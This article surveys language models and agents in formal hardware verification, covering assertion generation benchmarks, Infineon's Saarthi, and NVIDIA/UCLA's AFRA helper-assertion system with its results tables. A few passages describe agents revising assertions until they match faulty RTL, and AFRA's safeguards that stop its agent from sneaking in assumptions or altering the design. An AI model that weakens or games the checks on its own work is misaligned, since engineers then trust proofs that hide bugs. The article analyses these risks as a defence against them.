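*FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures how well language models write properties, using 79 assertions that experts wrote for common blocks such as queues and arbiters. Each model received the surrounding code and an English description of the missing assertion. An answer counted as correct if a formal tool proved it logically equivalent to the expert's. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote valid syntax in 91.1% of cases and an equivalent assertion in 45.6%.

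A more lenient score, which also accepted answers that implied the expert's assertion or followed from it, gave GPT-4o 58.2%. One of the questions shows how little such an answer can be worth. The requirement was that after a word enters a queue, a word eventually leaves:

```
wr_push |-> strong(##[0:$] rd_pop)     // expert
wr_push |-> ##[1:$] rd_pop             // GPT-4o
```

Here `##[0:$]` means "after zero or more ticks", and `strong` requires that the event happen. Without `strong`, SystemVerilog accepts any run in which the event could still happen later, which is always possible, so no queue can violate GPT-4o's version, even one that never releases a word. Any assertion implies one that is always true, so the expert's assertion implies GPT-4o's, and the lenient score counted the answer as partly right.

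In another part of the test, models saw only the RTL and had to suggest an important property. Many different answers can be good, so Kang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the tool could prove it on that RTL. An accurate description of the code therefore passes even if the code doesn't do what its designer wanted.

Infineon, a German chip maker, tried to automate the whole job with agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results. In *Saarthi*, Kumar, Gadde and colleagues describe a lead agent that reads the specification and lists the necessary properties in English. Other agents translate the list into assertions, criticise one another's work, run the formal tool and respond to counterexamples. If they cannot agree on an assertion after five rounds, a person supplies it.

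Kumar and colleagues put Saarthi's overall efficacy at around 40%. They measured how many runs finished, how much of the design the properties covered and how many properties the tool proved on the supplied RTL. Results varied widely between runs. With GPT-4o, three attempts at a simple queue proved 7%, 33% and 50% of the properties the agents wrote. Three attempts at a round-robin arbiter, a circuit that takes a few lines of RTL, produced no properties.

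### Properties that copy the bug

A property that a model derives from faulty RTL may simply describe the fault. Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, demonstrated this with a four-bit adder whose designer had made a mistake in the rule for carrying:

```
carry = (a && b) || (b && c) || (a && c)       // correct
carry = (a && b) || ((b && c) && (a && c))     // faulty
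```

The second half of the faulty rule requires all three bits to be 1, which `a && b` already covers, so the adder carries only when both `a` and `b` are 1. It computes 1 + 0 with an incoming carry as 0 instead of 2. A language model given this RTL wrote 14 assertions. When Mali and Karfa checked them on a correct adder, the formal tool could prove only five.

Feedback from a model checker can make the problem worse, because a counterexample shows only that the property and the design are inconsistent. Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, built an agent that looks up a design's signals, writes assertions and revises them for up to three rounds in response to the tool's feedback. Its edits include changing an assertion's conditions to match the behaviour the tool found. On 192 benchmark designs, the tool proved 82.0% of the agent's assertions on the given RTL, against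 43.2% for the same language model without tools.

Much of the gain came from repairing syntax and signal names, where the tool's error messages are a reliable guide. The agent corrected 59.3% of its syntax failures but fully recovered in only 20 of the 101 cases where the tool refuted an assertion. On a design with a bug, an agent that was better at revising refuted assertions would also be better at editing away the ones that had caught the bug.

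Infineon's later work raises the same concern. Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification*, added agents to Saarthi that find lines of RTL no property has exercised and write a property for each. Their example of such a property belongs to the RTL line `if (a && b) c <= d1`:

```
(a && b) |=> (c == $past(d1))
```

`$past(d1)` is the value of `d1` one tick earlier, so the property repeats the line in another notation. If the designer should have written `a || b`, the property still passes and the coverage report marks the line as checked. With the new agents and OpenAI's GPT-5, coverage rose on all five test designs. On an automotive block, it rose from 72.7% to 79.1%. The number of properties for that block grew from 35 to 89, while the share the tool proved fell from 62.2% to 51.7%. In the workflow, an expert checks the intended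 meaning of each property, and the value of the extra coverage depends on that check.

### Testing the properties themselves

Mali and Karfa recommend writing properties from the specification and using the RTL only to find the right signal names. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that this is difficult because specifications often describe behaviour loosely, while an assertion has to name exact signals and clock ticks.

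Vague specifications also lead to weak properties. Mali and Karfa had a language model write a moderately vague and a very vague version of the adder's specification, and then generated assertions from each. The formal tool proved all 23 assertions, but they covered only 15.9% of the design in one case and 7.5% in the other.

Many generated assertions also pass vacuously. Mali and Karfa examined the assertions that two generators, SANGAM and AssertionForge, produced for two designs. Between 22% and 33% passed vacuously, mainly because they used signal names that the RTL did not contain. Reported coverage was still 70% to 86%.

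A stricter test is whether a property catches bugs. *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses 83 open-source designs, each with a structured specification, a verified version of the RTL and 20 versions with one planted bug each. A good property should hold on the verified version and fail on some of the faulty ones. In one setting, the language model receives only the specification. In the other, it also receives RTL with five planted bugs, so a model that merely describes the code scores badly.

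This works for a benchmark, but a company checking a new chip has no verified version to compare with. *SpecAlign* (2026) proposes a method that does not need one. The method compares each property with the specification while the property is still in English, then translates the finished assertion back into English and compares again. These comparisons can expose a misreading, but they are not proofs, so an engineer still has to decide whether the property captures the intended behavior.

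### Helper assertions at DVCon 2026

Helper assertions avoid most of these difficulties, because the engineer has already chosen the property and the tool checks everything else. *AI Meets Formal* (Chen, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), a joint presentation by Synopsys, NVIDIA and Google at the verification conference DVCon, describes the process. When a proof stays bounded, a language model reads the design and suggests helpers. The tool tries to prove them, then uses only the proven ones in trying to prove the original property.

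NVIDIA tried this on three properties that had run for 10 to 12 hours without a full proof:

| Property | No helpers | Few helpers | More helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 cycles in 12 hours | 44 cycles in 2 hours (4 helpers) | Full proof in about 2 minutes (26 helpers) |
| 2 | 30 cycles in 10 hours | 35 cycles in 4 hours (4 helpers) | 40 cycles in 4 hours (18 helpers) |
| 3 | 37 cycles in 12 hours | 38 cycles in 4 hours (5 helpers) | 47 cycles in 4 hours (26 helpers) |

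In the runs with more helpers, 52% to 60% of the suggestions passed the tool's checks, and the rest wasted only computing time. Two of the three properties still ended with a bounded proof. NVIDIA concluded that the method had great potential but needed to scale better and reach full proofs.

### How AFRA builds a proof

In November 2026, Ding, Bai and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles and NVIDIA reported much stronger results in *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*. Their system, AFRA, is built around a language-model agent and the commercial model checker Jasper.

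The agent writes helper assertions, and Jasper tries to prove the property and all the helpers together by k-induction. When the induction fails, Jasper returns a counterexample to induction, and the agent revises the helpers. An ordinary coding agent can follow this loop, so Ding and colleagues studied finished proofs to find out where such agents get stuck.

They drew each proof as a graph. They removed each helper in turn and rechecked the remaining statements, discarding any that failed and repeating until no more failed. An arrow runs from the removed helper to each statement that failed without it. In the earlier example of a 64-word queue, the property that the right word leaves depends on the helper that the word is in a particular slot, which in turn depends on a helper limiting the number of words ahead. In one of NVIDIA's designs, the hard properties were on layers 7, 9 and 10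 of the graph.

Helpers near the top of a graph are hard to write because they often connect distant parts of a design. In 389 proofs, 59% of the upper-layer helpers related several modules, compared with 35% in the lower layers. Large groups of helpers can also depend on one another. In one training design, 57 helpers were provable only together, so if one was missing, the rest failed and the agent received a large number of counterexamples. The agent also gets little sign of progress, since the property stays unproved until the set is complete.

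AFRA lets the agent write bookkeeping code, extra registers that record information the design does not keep in one place. This is the technique an engineer uses by hand in tracking one word through a queue. For a unit of a network card, the agent's code counted the work items at each stage and recorded their identity numbers. Among the helpers in AFRA's proofs is this one:

```
!(sym == 2'd0 && trk_v) || trk_data == fifo.data[rrp + trk_ahead[2:0]]
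```

It places a tracked word in the slot given by the read position plus the number of words ahead of it, almost exactly as the hand-written helper for the 64-word queue does. The bookkeeping code may only observe the design, and the system rejects any that drives or constrains the RTL.

The other main addition is a search for spurious loops, which are cycles of unreachable states that lead to a violation. The three-bit counter with a pause input has one, because the induction can start from 6, stay there and then step to 7. The false alarm remains no matter how many ticks, K, the induction assumes. Requiring all the states to differ would remove it, but the extra computation grows with K. AFRA instead breaks each loop with a helper, in this case "never 6".

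AFRA therefore has Jasper search directly for a loop that ends in a violation. The agent works out why the design cannot enter that loop and writes a helper assertion that rules the loop out. Once the search finds no more loops, the agent chooses K to deal with the remaining false alarms. The search covers only loops of one or two states, and longer ones still reach the agent as ordinary counterexamples.

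This greatly reduces what the agent has to read. On tasks that AFRA solved fully and CILL, a rival helper-writing system, did not, AFRA's agent received about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) of loops per run. The raw counterexamples would have come to about 603,000 tokens, and the agent could not have recognised a loop in 98% of them because they showed no repeated state.

A helper is harmless only if the agent cannot add it as an assumption. Before each check, AFRA compares the list of assumptions with the original and does not run the check if anything has changed. It also applies the agent's file to a fresh copy of the design, so the agent cannot alter the RTL.

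### What AFRA proved

Ding and colleagues tested AFRA on 587 hard properties in 50 tasks from 13 design families. Eight families were open-source and contained 244 of the properties. The other five came from industrial processor and graphics designs and contained 343. Each method had four hours per task, except on one complex production design, where it had 24 hours.

| Method | Average over the 13 families | Share of all 587 properties |
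|---|---|---|
| AFRA with GPT-6.1-sol | 80.5% | about 64% |
| GPT-6.1-sol as an ordinary coding agent | 36.4% | about 22% |
| CILL with GPT-6.1-sol | 25.3% | about 14% |
| rIC3, winner of the 2025 model checking competition | 10.8% | about 9% |
| Jasper alone | 3.2% | about 2% |

The published averages give every family equal weight, whether it has 3 properties or 288. The last column, calculated from the results for each family, counts every property equally. AFRA scores lower by that measure because it proved only about half of the 288 properties in the largest family, but it still leads the best rival by a little over 40 percentage points.

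The fairest comparison is with the ordinary coding agent, which used the same language model and the same model checker. Some of the other systems were at a disadvantage because Ding and colleagues had to rebuild two of them from published descriptions, and several could not read one of the production designs and scored zero on it. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests on NVIDIA's production designs.

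AFRA proved all 104 properties of a production design with 68,400 lines of RTL, while no rival method proved any property in that design's family. Across the whole family, AFRA's two runs proved roughly 36% and 72% of the properties. On the five production families, the agent proved 14.0% of properties without bookkeeping code or the loop search, 36.7% with bookkeeping code alone, and 74.2% with both.

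Once AFRA had found the helpers, Jasper took between 1.6 and 21 minutes to check the proof for each of the ten production tasks that AFRA solved completely. Without the helpers, Jasper found no full proof of any task in 12 hours. This speed is useful because engineers have to rerun proofs after every design change. A change can also make a helper false, as happened in the hand-written proofs about the Pentium 4's scheduler. Ding and colleagues do not say how often AFRA would have to find new helpers.

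They also trained a smaller open model, which costs less to run. Its reward measured how much of a known proof graph the agent's helper assertions recovered, so an unfinished attempt could still earn credit. Inside AFRA, this model proved 32.7% on average, up from 22.8% before training, and further training raised the figure to 36.3%.

Ding and colleagues do not claim automatic sign-off, which would require a complete set of properties, and they leave out bug hunting. Human experts wrote the properties for the production designs and reviewed those for the open-source ones. All of them were safety properties, so AFRA proved freedom from deadlock only by showing that something happens within a fixed number of ticks.

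NVIDIA's DVCon experiment used at most 26 helpers per property. AFRA's proofs averaged between 84 and 994 helpers per task, depending on the production family. The two unfinished DVCon properties may therefore have needed more helpers and a better way to find them, but nobody has published a test of AFRA on those properties.

### Language models and IC3

IC3 builds its own helper assertions as many small clauses. *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest clauses while the algorithm runs, and a solver checks each one before it enters the proof. In an example from the paper, a security check requires two copies of a controller to always finish at the same time. An ordinary IC3 engine generalised from one bad state to a rule about a single bit, which stopped holding after a few clock cycles. Given the RTL, the language model proposed that both copies are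 always in the same state, which stays true and helps to complete the proof.

On one processor core, Agentic-IC3 solved 10 of 14 problems within an hour, while rIC3 and the adaptive A-IC3 solved five each. One of the ten was a two-copy timing check of a floating-point divider, adapted from the SecIC3 tests. Agentic-IC3 proved it in under nine minutes, whereas SecIC3 had reached 103 cycles in an hour. But Fan and colleagues mostly chose problems that are hard for ordinary engines, and the language model increased the time for an easy one, a multiplier, from 3 seconds to 21. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt Agentic-IC3 for their own test, it proved 14.1% on average.

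A language model can also rewrite the model checker itself. This is riskier than writing helper assertions, because a faulty helper fails its check but a faulty model checker may report a proof that does not exist. In *IC3-Evolve*, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2026) let a language model make 200 rounds of small changes to a simple IC3 program. They accepted a change only if separate programs confirmed every proof and every counterexample. This check rejected one change that would have solved nine more test problems.

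The finished program needs no language model to run. It solved 225 of 302 industrial problems. rIC3 solved 182 when run as a single engine with the same general-purpose SAT solver, rather than as the full set of engines that won the competition. The extra solutions were all proofs. Each program found 36 counterexamples, while the simple program that Miao and colleagues started from had found 39.

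### Repairing the design

After a counterexample, a language model can also propose a correction to the RTL, and the model checker can then test the property again. IBM's engineers checked their own corrections this way on POWER7. The check only catches errors that violate a written property. For example, if an arbiter grants the bus to two requesters at once, a repair that stops serving requester 1 altogether satisfies the rule against double grants. Catching this faulty repair requires another property, that every request succeeds.

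Zheng and colleagues list repairs among the outputs that can pass the available checks without doing what the designer intended, so model-checked repair has the same weakness as generated properties. Ding and colleagues leave repair during proof construction to future work.

### What chip teams and vendors report

Verification Academy's 2026 survey asked about AI for the first time. Of 604 participants, 82.8% said they used it beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% said they had integrated it broadly across verification. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, and the leading uses were debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage, so the figures do not show how many teams use language models in proofs.

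Participants named integration with existing tools, data quality and lack of trust as the main obstacles. Siemens cites the gap between the two figures as a reason to connect AI tools into larger workflows, an argument that also promotes its products.

Synopsys's claims need the same caution. In the DVCon presentation, the company credits its assertion-writing assistant with higher productivity and "superior accuracy". It also reports scores on its own scale, which combines how well the properties test the design, whether they fail falsely and whether they follow coding guidelines. The assistant scored about 75% on a linked-list queue and 61% on an arbiter, but about 3% on a scheduler for PCIe, a standard connection between chips. Synopsys says the assistant struggles to understand what to verify in highly complex designs.

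In its part of the presentation, NVIDIA estimated that formal verification engineers spend 25% of their time debugging, 25% writing code, 15% planning, and 8% turning bounded proofs into full ones. Even a tool that wrote perfect helper assertions would therefore save engineers little of their present work, although it could make full proofs possible where teams now settle for bounded ones.

### How far the size limit has moved

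AFRA's largest production design had 118,900 lines of RTL, 29 times as many as the largest design in earlier work on language models that complete proofs. This design, with 104 proved properties, is somewhat smaller than a cluster of an Intel processor (a few hundred thousand lines) and far smaller than the whole Pentium 4 (more than a million). Lines of code are only a rough guide to the number of stored bits, so this size is hard to compare with earlier records.

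The more important change is that AFRA reached that size by working on the RTL itself, with a result that Jasper could check in minutes. Intel's Optane group had to write smaller models by hand before it could prove the absence of deadlock in a large group of blocks. For these properties, finding the right helper assertions had been a much bigger obstacle than computing power, and used to take specialists weeks or months.

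The worst case has not changed, and some fairly small designs are still hard to verify. AFRA proved 57% of the properties of CVA6, an open-source processor, and 37% of those of OpenPiton, a design with many processor cores. Neither design has more than about 20,000 lines of code. Some properties may have no short list of helper assertions.

People also still have to write the properties and the assumptions about neighbouring blocks. Intel's proofs on the Core i7 missed five errors. Two were in logic that the engineers had not finished verifying, and a faster way of finding helper assertions might have caught them. The other three came from a wrong or incomplete specification, and AFRA would have proved the same faulty statements.
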